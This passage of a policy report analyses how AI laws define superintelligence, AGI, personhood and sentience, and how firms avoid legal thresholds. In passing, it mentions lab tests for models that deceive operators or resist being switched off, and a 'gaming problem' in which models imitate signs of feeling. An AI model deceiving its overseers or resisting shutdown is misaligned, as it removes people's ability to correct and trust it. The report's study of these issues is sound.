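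A 2026 bill relies on the concept much more heavily. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any that existed. Individuals who tried to violate or get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

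The summary gives two definitions, and a system has to meet only one of them. The first resembles the second condition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but replaces "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range of domains or tasks". This definition requires neither autonomy nor the ability to escape control. Current chatbots can match a typical person at translation, programming, mathematics and legal questions, which most people would call a broad range. On that reading, the ban would cover products already on sale.

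The sponsors may not mind, since they also want to pause the development of advanced AI until the new agency is running. But the ban would outlast the pause. Developers would reply that "human" must mean expert, or that the range must include practical judgement. Because violators could go to prison, American judges would apply the vagueness doctrine most strictly, and there would be a serious risk of their striking down a definition that can be read to cover or exclude the same product.

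The other definition covers AI that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, and no court would apply it to a translation program. However, nobody can test for this ability directly. A laboratory can check whether a model breaks into computers, deceives its operators or resists being switched off, but somebody then has to judge whether these abilities are enough to disempower humanity. Developers could also break the ban before they know it, because it covers development and many of a model's abilities become apparent only after training.

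### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban, President Donald Trump gave the same word a different meaning. Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, which therefore covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including a spam filter. Congress took that wording almost directly from the OECD's 2019 definition.

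The order has not changed which systems any law covers. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless separately amended. It also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

Usage is already inconsistent. Giella found federal web pages that use both terms, sometimes for the same project. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for the most advanced language models, those close to or beyond real superintelligence.

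Another part of the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November. According to Wiley, the draft may include changes to the statutory definition of AI and to other federal laws. If Congress adopted them, a change that began as branding could alter the scope of those laws. Until then, the main danger is for drafters who use "superintelligence" without defining it, because a court would have to decide whether the word covers a spam filter or only a machine that could overthrow the government.

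### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had trouble writing general intelligence into an agreement, even with good lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and only each other to satisfy. Willison (2026) traces their attempts from 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's money but did not want any one company to control AGI, so it licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI.

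OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of this definition is open to dispute. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the wages they earn, and a system good at highly paid office work could meet the threshold for wages long before the one for hours. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, although OpenAI stood to gain from the answer.

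In 2023 the companies added a financial test, which The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes as a definition of "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Those profits came to about $100 billion, including $92 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft had to approve the method for calculating them.

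The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the systems had to generate the money. The later report and the wording that Willison quotes both refer to the ability to generate it, which is a very different test. Accountants can check past profits, but assessing the ability to earn them requires a forecast of prices, costs and competitors. The financial test therefore still requires much of the judgement that it seemed to remove.

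Profit is also a strange measure of intelligence. A very popular chatbot might earn $100 billion over a decade without being able to do most people's jobs, and a system that could do all of them might earn little if five rivals sold the same thing cheaply. But the definition served its purpose whether or not it described AGI, because investors mostly wanted to be sure of their returns before losing their rights.

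In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced revised terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This addressed the conflict of interest, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI. The companies also made the panel's decision less important. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 even if AGI came first, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end by 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI. When AGI arrived, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would still stop and Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights.

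In April 2026, the companies removed most of what was left of the AGI clause. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the clause is gone.

The two companies tried a description of AGI, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling on dates. A date works for a payment because both sides mainly need to know how much they will get and for how long. It would not work for a safety law because a dangerous system could arrive before the date or long after it.

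The one provision of the 2025 agreement about building AGI, rather than paying for it, relies on something an engineer can measure, which makes it closer to what a legislature needs. Microsoft had reportedly been barred from developing AGI by itself until 2030, and the new terms lifted that restriction. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

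## Sentience and consciousness as legal criteria

Some legislators have written clauses about whether an AI system can feel, whereas generality and superintelligence concern what it can do. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Consciousness is the wider capacity to have any experience, including neutral ones such as seeing the colour grey. Scientists have no agreed test for either in a machine.

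A law can make sentience a condition for protection, as a British act on animal welfare does. This approach requires evidence about what a being feels, but two others do not. A legislature can declare that something is not sentient, as a bill in Ohio would do for all AI, or it can regulate products that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do, as California does with companion chatbots.

### Ohio House Bill 469

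Thaddeus Claggett, a member of the Ohio House of Representatives, introduced his bill in September 2025. He wants to stop people from blaming software for what they did with it. He told the Ohio Capital Journal (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025) that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also has a religious reason, believing that God made humans in his image and that no machine, however well built, can share that nature.

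The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* contains these main rules:

| Subject | Rule | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Status | AI systems are nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law, and nobody may treat them as conscious or as persons | Which Ohio law depends on sentience |
| Marriage | A marriage or similar union with an AI system is void | Very little |
| Management | An AI system cannot serve as an officer, director, manager or in a similar role | Whether a human manager may follow the software's advice every time |
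| Property | An AI system cannot own anything, and its assets belong to whoever is responsible for its development, deployment or operation | Who gets the assets if those are three different firms |
| Liability | The owner or user is responsible for harm, and the developer or manufacturer may be liable for defects | How an owner and a user share the blame |
| Safety | Owners must supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, and developers, manufacturers and owners must "prioritize safety mechanisms" | How much safety is enough |
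| Incidents | Owners or developers must report deaths, serious injuries and major property damage | Which of them must report |

The bill also prevents a company from escaping liability by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained", and it allows claims against parent companies that use underfunded subsidiaries to avoid paying damages.

These provisions apply to "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, including systems that use only "rules-based logic". TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, objected that the definition could cover any data-driven or rules-based software. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, thought the bill commendable but agreed that the definition was too broad, since it would include spellcheckers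 and GPS navigation.

The objection is stronger for some parts of the bill than for others. The provisions that declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry place no burden on the maker of a spellchecker. But a delivery company would have to supervise its satnavs, because their directions can affect public safety. A drafter could keep the wide definition for the rules about status and use a narrower one for the duties.

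The witnesses also disagreed about what the liability rules would change. TechNet called them "an existential risk" for developers and argued that product liability law already covers defective design. Scott said that product liability law generally doesn't cover software, because software is not tangible property. He suggested extending it to software but exempting open-source developers, who might be unable to bear the cost.

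Claggett promised to tighten the definition of AI. Strohacker (2025) noted another drafting problem in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, which is that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. The technology committee held three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. In August 2026, the House's committee page, *Technology and Innovation*, listed no later step. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state would probably miss its December deadline for passing any substantial AI rules. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the two-year session, and their sponsors have to start again.

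### Personhood bans in other states

Ohio's wording resembles that of an earlier bill, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462* of 2025, which also declared AI systems non-sentient for all purposes. A House committee approved a successor in 2026 by 10 votes to 0, and nobody spoke against it at the hearing, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. The successor lets firms demonstrate proper oversight by following a recognised standard for managing AI risks, an issue Ohio's bill leaves open.

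The states that have enacted personhood bans did not declare anything about sentience when they did so. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have it, so a state can grant it to things that feel nothing. A state can also refuse it to beings that can feel.

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny legal personhood to AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that Representative Tammy Nichols first proposed to deny personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", along with AI and the environment. That wording covered humans, who are animals, and arguably companies, as inanimate objects. Her revised version specified "nonhuman animals" and protected the status of companies. Nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for AI, animals, objects or the environment, and Nichols called her bill "proactive".

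The final text, the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), still has an odd cutoff date, protecting business entities that Idaho law recognised "prior to July 1, 2022". A court would presumably read this as referring to kinds of entity, so a company founded in 2023 would still be a person.

The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, bodies of water, land and many other things. The statute defines "real property" but not "artificial intelligence". The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law in court, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. For AI, at least, the missing definition does little harm, because a software company that is unsure whether its product counts as AI loses nothing if the product cannot be a person.

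Liebman explains that North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood to both AI and corporations. Legislators removed the ban and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. SAN's news report *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* therefore overstates what happened when it lists North Dakota among the states with bans.

Tennessee also used a definition in a law of April 2026. The word "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy, a bill tracker. The sponsors cited robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots that had run for office, in the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

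Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that banning AI personhood would stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. The House passed his bill 94 to 2, according to LexBlog. But the state ended up with almost no new AI rules, and Maynard told HPPR that he might bring back some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Kentucky, a proposed law against AI personhood would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

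These bans mostly confirm the existing legal position. Liebman found no court or government that had recognised an AI system as a person, apart from Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that a robot called Sophia was a citizen. That announcement was probably a publicity stunt. The bans also leave a gap that Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, has pointed out. A company is already a legal person, so an AI system that made all of a company's decisions could sign contracts and buy property through it. Idaho's ban does not address this. Ohio's rule against AI managers would, though a company could still appoint a human who approved whatever the software proposed.

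### What the declaration adds

Ohio's bill declares AI nonsentient, but its other rules would work the same way without that declaration. The bill bans AI personhood in a separate sentence. Other sections separately prohibit AI systems from marrying, owning a house or being held responsible for an accident, and none of those sections mentions sentience.

In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, agree that people should not be able to marry chatbots and think it unlikely that today's systems are sentient. But they argue that the law already prevents people from marrying animals without having to deny that animals have feelings.

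Scott asked for the bill to refer to consciousness instead of sentience, because animals are sentient but nobody would trust them with important decisions. By consciousness he meant autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness, which is narrower than the usual meaning in philosophy. The bill denies that AI has either property, so changing the word would not change anyone's legal obligations.

The declaration would matter more if the evidence changed. Alexander and Simon object that no amount of testing could then establish that an AI system was conscious under Ohio law. They prefer the approach of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that many American states have adopted. The Act defines death as the irreversible loss of either heart and lung function or all brain function, and leaves the tests to "accepted medical standards", which doctors can update without a new statute.

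Ohio's legislators could reply that they are only settling how the law treats AI, and that courts often classify things for legal purposes. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanically they are fruit. But the customs office had to classify tomatoes to know what duty to charge, whereas nothing in Ohio's bill depends on whether AI is sentient.

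Ohio's declaration also rules out more than a personhood ban does. States punish cruelty to dogs without treating dogs as persons, and Idaho or Utah could likewise punish cruelty to AI if it turned out to suffer. In Ohio, a court or agency would first have to wait for the legislature to repeal the declaration, and that delay would serve no purpose.

Some of Alexander and Simon's other arguments are weaker. They worry that a veteran with an AI-controlled prosthetic limb might be unable to marry, but the bill bars AI systems from marriage, not people who use them. They suggest banning marriage to "text-based auto-regressive LLMs", language models that write one word or word fragment after another. That ban would go out of date as soon as chatbots used another technique. A rule that only humans can marry would not need to define AI.

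### Octopuses and crabs in British law

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 protects animals because they are sentient, but it lists the animals it covers instead of defining sentience or requiring anyone to test for it. It covers all vertebrates except humans, along with cephalopod molluscs, such as octopuses and squid, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation.

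The Act provides modest protection. A committee can report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to how a policy might harm animals as sentient beings, and ministers must respond to Parliament within three months. The Act does not ban boiling lobsters alive, and it gives animals no rights.

The original bill covered only vertebrates. The government commissioned a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to review the evidence on cephalopods and decapods, and added both groups after the team reported in November 2021. The team examined more than 300 studies against eight criteria. The right-hand column below shows how the same criteria might be applied to a language model, and is not from the review.

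| Criterion for animals | Applied to a language model |
|---|---|
| It has nociceptors (receptors for harmful stimuli) | It has none |
| It has brain regions that combine information from different senses | It has no brain, and whether parts of the network do a similar job is debatable |
| Nerves connect the receptors to those regions | There is nothing to connect |
| Painkillers or similar drugs change its response to harm | Drugs cannot affect it, though researchers can alter the network's internal activity |
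| It weighs harm against reward | It can do so in text |
| It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound | It has no body, but can describe doing so |
| It learns associations, beyond just getting used to a stimulus | It learns associations during training |
| It values a painkiller when injured | It can ask for one |

Researchers testing the last four animal criteria try to rule out simple reflexes. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were less likely to leave a kind of shell they liked than one they didn't, which suggests they were weighing the shock against the shell's value. Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses later avoided the chamber where this had happened and preferred one where they had received a local anaesthetic.

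The reviewers rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from very low to very high, based on the amount and reliability of the evidence. They then counted the criteria that each group met with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial and two as some evidence. Octopuses met seven and true crabs met five.

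These boundaries are conventions, and no experiment could show that five criteria are strong evidence but four are not. A low count could also mean that nobody had done the studies. The reviewers therefore recommended protecting all cephalopods and all decapods, including species that scientists had hardly examined. The list is deliberately over-inclusive, and it is easy to apply because biologists agree on what a decapod is. AI has no equivalent classification. Two language models with the same design can differ greatly after training, and their developers may replace both within a year.

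### The gaming problem

The criteria about nerves and drugs assume an animal body, so no language model can meet them. But a language model can meet several of the criteria about behaviour without feeling anything. Kristin Andrews and Birch described this second problem in a 2023 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, and Birch calls it the "gaming problem".

A language model can produce the behaviour that people associate with feelings whether or not it has any, because its training rewards imitating human writing. It can do so without intending to deceive anyone. The writing it learns from includes descriptions of pain, fear and grief, and probably the scientific papers on how to test for them. A crab that rubs an injury, by contrast, did not learn to do so from descriptions of people in pain.

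A 2024 experiment illustrates the difficulty of testing language models for sentience. Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Jonathan Birch, asked models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but told them that the highest-scoring option came with pain of a stated intensity. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up points once the stated pain passed a certain level. The same behaviour in a crab would count as evidence of sentience. But the models were only told about the pain, and they could have learned to avoid it from stories in which people avoid severe pain. The researchers did not conclude that the models felt anything.

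Asking a model whether it is conscious is no better, because developers can train it to give either answer. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, partly because its replies included claims that it was. In guidelines published in 2025, OpenAI instructed its models not to claim confidently that they are or are not conscious. When Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, interviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model's answers about its own experience changed depending on how interviewers framed the questions.

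A legal test for sentience or consciousness based on behaviour would give developers a reason to influence the result. A firm that sells artificial friends may earn more if they claim to love their customers. If the same claim brought expensive welfare duties, the firm could train its chatbots to deny having feelings without changing anything else about them. The criterion is therefore flawed, because a developer could change a system's legal status without changing whether it has feelings.

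### Looking inside the system

Birch suggests looking for signs of consciousness in how a system works, which are harder to imitate than signs in its behaviour. The best-known attempt is a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues. They worked out what a computer would need to be conscious under each of several scientific theories, which gave them 14 "indicator properties".

Global workspace theory provides four of these indicators. It holds that the mind contains many specialised modules that work in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space with limited capacity that broadcasts it to all of them. An inspector would therefore look for such modules, a bottleneck that forces them to compete, a broadcast to every module, and a way of directing attention so that the system can use the modules in turn on a complex task. Other indicators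 come from theories about feedback within perception or about a system's ability to monitor its own perceptions, and two concern agency and having a body.

The report concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that had the indicators. Simon, who co-wrote the Ohio commentary, also co-wrote a revised version of the report, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. That version treats the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower people's confidence that a system is conscious. It doesn't set a threshold, so a legislature would have to invent one.

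A pass mark would be hard to defend because theories of consciousness conflict. The indicators are based on the assumption that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends instead on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have almost none whatever software it ran. Others, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think consciousness may depend on being alive. In 2025 a large collaboration published an experiment in *Nature* that tested predictions of integrated information theory against those of global workspace theory. The results challenged important parts of both.

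Even people who accept the same theory can disagree about a particular system. The 2023 report found only a weak case that language models have a global workspace. In 2024, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that if global workspace theory is true, agents built from language models might already be conscious or need only small changes to become so. Two inspectors who had read the same literature could therefore reach opposite conclusions. They would also need access to the developer's code. The indicators are useful for choosing systems to study, but they can't yet determine a law's scope.

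### Metzinger's moratorium

In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness, because he worried about how much suffering it could cause. As Liebman explains, a programmer might one day create billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. Preventing their creation would avoid a dilemma over their rights. Leaving them without rights could be an atrocity, but granting them rights such as the vote would give great power to whoever controlled them.

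Metzinger's proposed ban depends on what researchers intend and know. It would clearly cover a laboratory that announces a project to build a conscious machine. Most AI companies have no such aim, so the ban would usually depend on whether they "knowingly" risked creating one, and what they know depends on the theory of consciousness they accept. A company that accepted integrated information theory, for example, could run any program on ordinary chips without knowingly risking the creation of a conscious machine.

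The word "knowingly" also gives companies a reason not to study their models. A company that studied its models and found several indicators would have to stop, while a competitor that never looked could carry on. A drafter could replace "knowingly" with an objective standard, such as what a reasonable developer should have known, but a court would then have to choose among the theories.

A law could ban particular designs without anyone having to know whether a system is conscious, but it could also stop a great deal of ordinary research. Several indicators of consciousness, such as sharing information widely within a system or pursuing goals flexibly, are also features that engineers add to make AI more useful. Whether a ban is worth the lost research depends on how likely such designs are to produce suffering, which nobody knows.

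### Precaution under uncertainty

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch argues that governments should not wait for the scientific debate to end. He proposes that they ask whether something is a "sentience candidate". To qualify, there must be evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to work out what might harm the candidate and what precautions would help. Birch wants the precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge whether they are, because that judgment involves values as well as science.

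He adds that AI regulation should run ahead of the current technology, since a system might become a sentience candidate before legislators could respond. He proposes a licensing scheme for companies whose work risks creating sentience candidates, even if that is not their aim. They would have to follow a code of practice and be open about their work. This is milder than Metzinger's ban because the companies could continue their research.

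The argument is persuasive for crabs because stunning a crab before killing it costs little, so little is lost if crabs turn out to feel nothing. The argument is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows what would make a language model's existence better or worse. In 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, which costs the company very little. But its evidence that the models might benefit came partly from their stated preferences and apparent distress, so the gaming problem applies here too.

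A "realistic possibility" is also difficult to turn into a threshold. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long have argued that people should give AI systems some moral consideration if there is at least a one in a thousand (0.1%) chance that they are conscious, and that some systems will pass this threshold by 2030. Suppose that consciousness requires five independent conditions. An evaluator who gives a system a 30% chance of meeting each condition gets an overall chance of 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, which is above the threshold. Reasonable experts could easily differ enough that another evaluator would estimate 20% for each, which gives about 0.03%, below the threshold.

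Other critics fear that precaution would harm people. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and two legal scholars argued in 2017 that legal personhood for machines would help powerful humans escape responsibility, a concern Claggett shares. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in 2025 that work on AI welfare was premature and would encourage people to believe that chatbots were conscious. Birch has also warned that millions of users will wrongly attribute human-like consciousness to chatbots that are only playing a role. These objections to precaution are strongest against giving AI rights, and have less force against a duty to investigate and report, which leaves the company responsible for its product and gives the chatbot no rights.

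### Companion chatbots

Legislators can deal with that problem without knowing whether a chatbot feels anything. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing "anthropomorphic features" and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions.

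If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is artificial. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

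This is still a capability trigger, and phrases such as "social needs" are vague. But a court can examine conversations, marketing and users' reactions more easily than a machine's inner life. A developer who wanted to fall outside the definition would have to make the chatbot less human-like or less able to sustain a relationship, which would probably reduce the risk the law addresses.

The exemptions matter because almost any modern chatbot can hold a friendly conversation. California excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, some characters in video games, and simple voice-controlled speakers. The word "only" means a general assistant is probably covered if people also use it for company. Georgia goes further, covering chatbots embedded in other platforms with no exemption, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

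Other states have attached different legal consequences to similar ideas. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human. Colorado's law on conversational AI has a rule for minors who ask whether they are talking to a human, as Taft explains. A Tennessee bill copied California's definition but added criminal penalties, as reported in PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. The legislature eventually reduced it to a study, due in January 2027. Despite its ban on AI personhood, Utah regulates mental health chatbots partly according to whether a reasonable person would believe they can provide therapy. Suppliers of these chatbots may not sell users' identifiable health information, according to FPF's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026).

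California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes it as prohibiting companion chatbots for children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviors. An operator would have had to rule out foreseeable harmful behavior in any conversation, which is much harder than adding a notice or an emergency procedure.

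Scott recommended regular reminders that a chatbot is not human because they could "help break the illusion of consciousness", but a user can know that a companion is software and still believe that it suffers when she logs off. A notice that addressed this belief would have to go beyond "this is an AI". The state could require a notice that the chatbot has no feelings, which would mean taking Ohio's position, or that nobody knows whether it does, which might make some users more attached to it.

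## How firms respond to a legal line

A company whose hiring tool or chatbot falls just within a law's scope can comply, or it can change something so that the law no longer applies. Economists have measured this choice in other industries, mostly where a law's scope depends on a number such as a weight or a headcount. There is much less evidence about AI firms, but these results give some idea of what to expect from them.

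### When avoidance pays

A firm has a financial reason to avoid a law if avoidance costs less than compliance, allowing for the chance that it fails. Let C be the cost of complying, A the cost of the change that takes the firm outside the law, p the chance that a regulator rejects the firm's position, and F the fine. A firm that loses the argument pays the fine and then has to comply anyway, so avoidance pays if:

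A + p × (F + C) < C

Suppose a law covers software that ranks job applicants, the fine is €1 million, and the regulator would reject a doubtful description 10% of the time. These figures are invented.

| Option | Direct cost | Expected cost of losing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | €300,000 | None | €300,000 |
| Remove the ranking feature | €500,000 in lost sales | None | €500,000 |
| Keep the feature but call it "sorting" | €20,000 in legal fees | 10% × €1.3 million = €130,000 | €150,000 |

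The new description is the cheapest option. It would no longer be the cheapest if the chance of rejection rose above about 22%, or if the fine rose to €2.5 million. The firm would also do better to comply if compliance cost only €100,000, because the new description would then cost €130,000. But if the regulator could order the firm to comply and not fine it, the expected cost of the new description would fall to €50,000.

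Real firms are less calculating than those in this model. Some comply because their managers dislike breaking the law or because customers ask for proof, and others have never heard of the law. The model is still useful for comparing two versions of a clause, because it shows which one makes avoidance more attractive.

A firm can avoid the law by removing the ranking feature or by renaming it. If the firm removes the feature, the software can no longer rank anyone unfairly, and the legislature might be happy for every firm to do this. Renaming it leaves applicants facing the same ranking without the law's safeguards. A drafter should therefore try to make renaming less attractive to firms than a redesign that lowers the risk.

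### Heavier cars in Japan

Avoidance can also increase the harm that a law is supposed to reduce. Japan sets fuel-economy targets for new cars by weight, and the targets get easier in steps as weight increases. Until a new standard arrived in 2009, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre at 1,520 kg, so a manufacturer could get an easier target by adding a little weight to a car just below that line.

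Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every model on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of versions at each weight, then checked whether more versions than the curve predicted sat at the weights where the standard stepped. At 1,520 kg there were 3.75 times as many. When a new standard put the steps at different weights, the clusters moved to those weights, which is hard to explain unless manufacturers were responding to the rule.

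Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by 110 kg on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which defeats the purpose of the law, and they are more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars. Ito and Sallee's rough estimate is that the added weight causes about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

A clause that firms can partly avoid may still be the best one available. A single target for all cars would have been much harder for makers of large cars to meet than the weight-based target. In the researchers' simulations, the weight-based rule did better overall than a single target if manufacturers could not trade credits with one another, even after counting the distortion.

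### French companies with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees, requiring it to set up a works council (a body that represents staff), create a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of manufacturers drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. It estimated from the shape of the drop and the shortage of larger firms that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. It put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

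Companies report their own employee numbers in those tax records. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted employees from payroll records, which are hard to falsify because a company files details of every worker and faces heavy fines for errors. Using the same definition of size, they found no cluster of companies at 49 employees. The share of companies declaring too few employees jumped from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees often left out one, those with 51 often left out two, and so on.

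Companies can under-report their size because almost nobody checks the headcount on the tax form. It doesn't affect their tax, and labour inspectors don't use it because the labour laws define size differently. But it is often the only figure the public can see, so a union looking for companies without a works council has to rely on it. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of companies with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25% to 60% once the declared size passed 49 employees.

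Garicano and colleagues had considered false reporting but doubted that it mattered much, because France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009 and companies just below the threshold invested more per worker, as expected if they were really holding back from hiring. But leaving workers out of the count also raises reported investment per worker, so the investment evidence is weaker than it looks. The more direct payroll comparison suggests that the cluster at 49 comes mostly from misreporting on the forms. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), a related working paper, concludes that the threshold may have had only limited effects on companies' growth. The estimate of 3.4% of GDP is probably too high, because it assumes that companies above the line obeyed the law.

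### What carries over to AI

Japanese manufacturers changed their cars, while many French companies changed only the number of employees they reported, probably because outsiders can weigh a car more easily than they can count a company's staff. Firms can be expected to change whatever is cheapest to change, which will often be the paperwork if nobody checks it. This probably applies to AI laws too, since many of them depend on a system's stated purpose or on how a customer says it uses the system.

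The size of these effects does not carry over to AI. Adding 110 kg to a car requires engineering and materials, whereas an AI firm can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon or switch off a feature with an update. That suggests AI firms would avoid the law more often, but the largest developers also attract far more attention than a French company with 51 employees. Avoidance is not inevitable in other industries either. Ito and Sallee cite one study in which American livestock farms shrank to stay under a regulatory threshold. In another study they cite, firms moved to counties with looser air pollution rules but showed no sign of changing their size to qualify for an exemption.

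### Four ways to leave an AI law

| Move | Example | Does the risk fall? | How a regulator could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redescribe the purpose | Uber argued that its self-driving cars were not autonomous | No | Compare the description with what customers do |
| Redesign the feature | A hiring program writes summaries instead of giving scores | Only if recruiters rely on it less | Compare decisions made with each version |
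| Split the product | One company calculates a score and another makes the decision | No | Examine both companies' parts together |
| Leave the property unmeasured | A developer never tests whether its model can help make a weapon | No | Require the test |

A firm can combine these moves. A New York employer, for instance, can describe a tool as a minor part of its hiring process and decline to measure how often recruiters follow it.

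In France, a company that splits in two must keep separate accounts and show that each half operates independently. Garicano and colleagues found the drop at 50 employees among stand-alone companies too, so splitting could not explain all of it. Software is easier to divide because one firm can sell a component to another under an ordinary contract.

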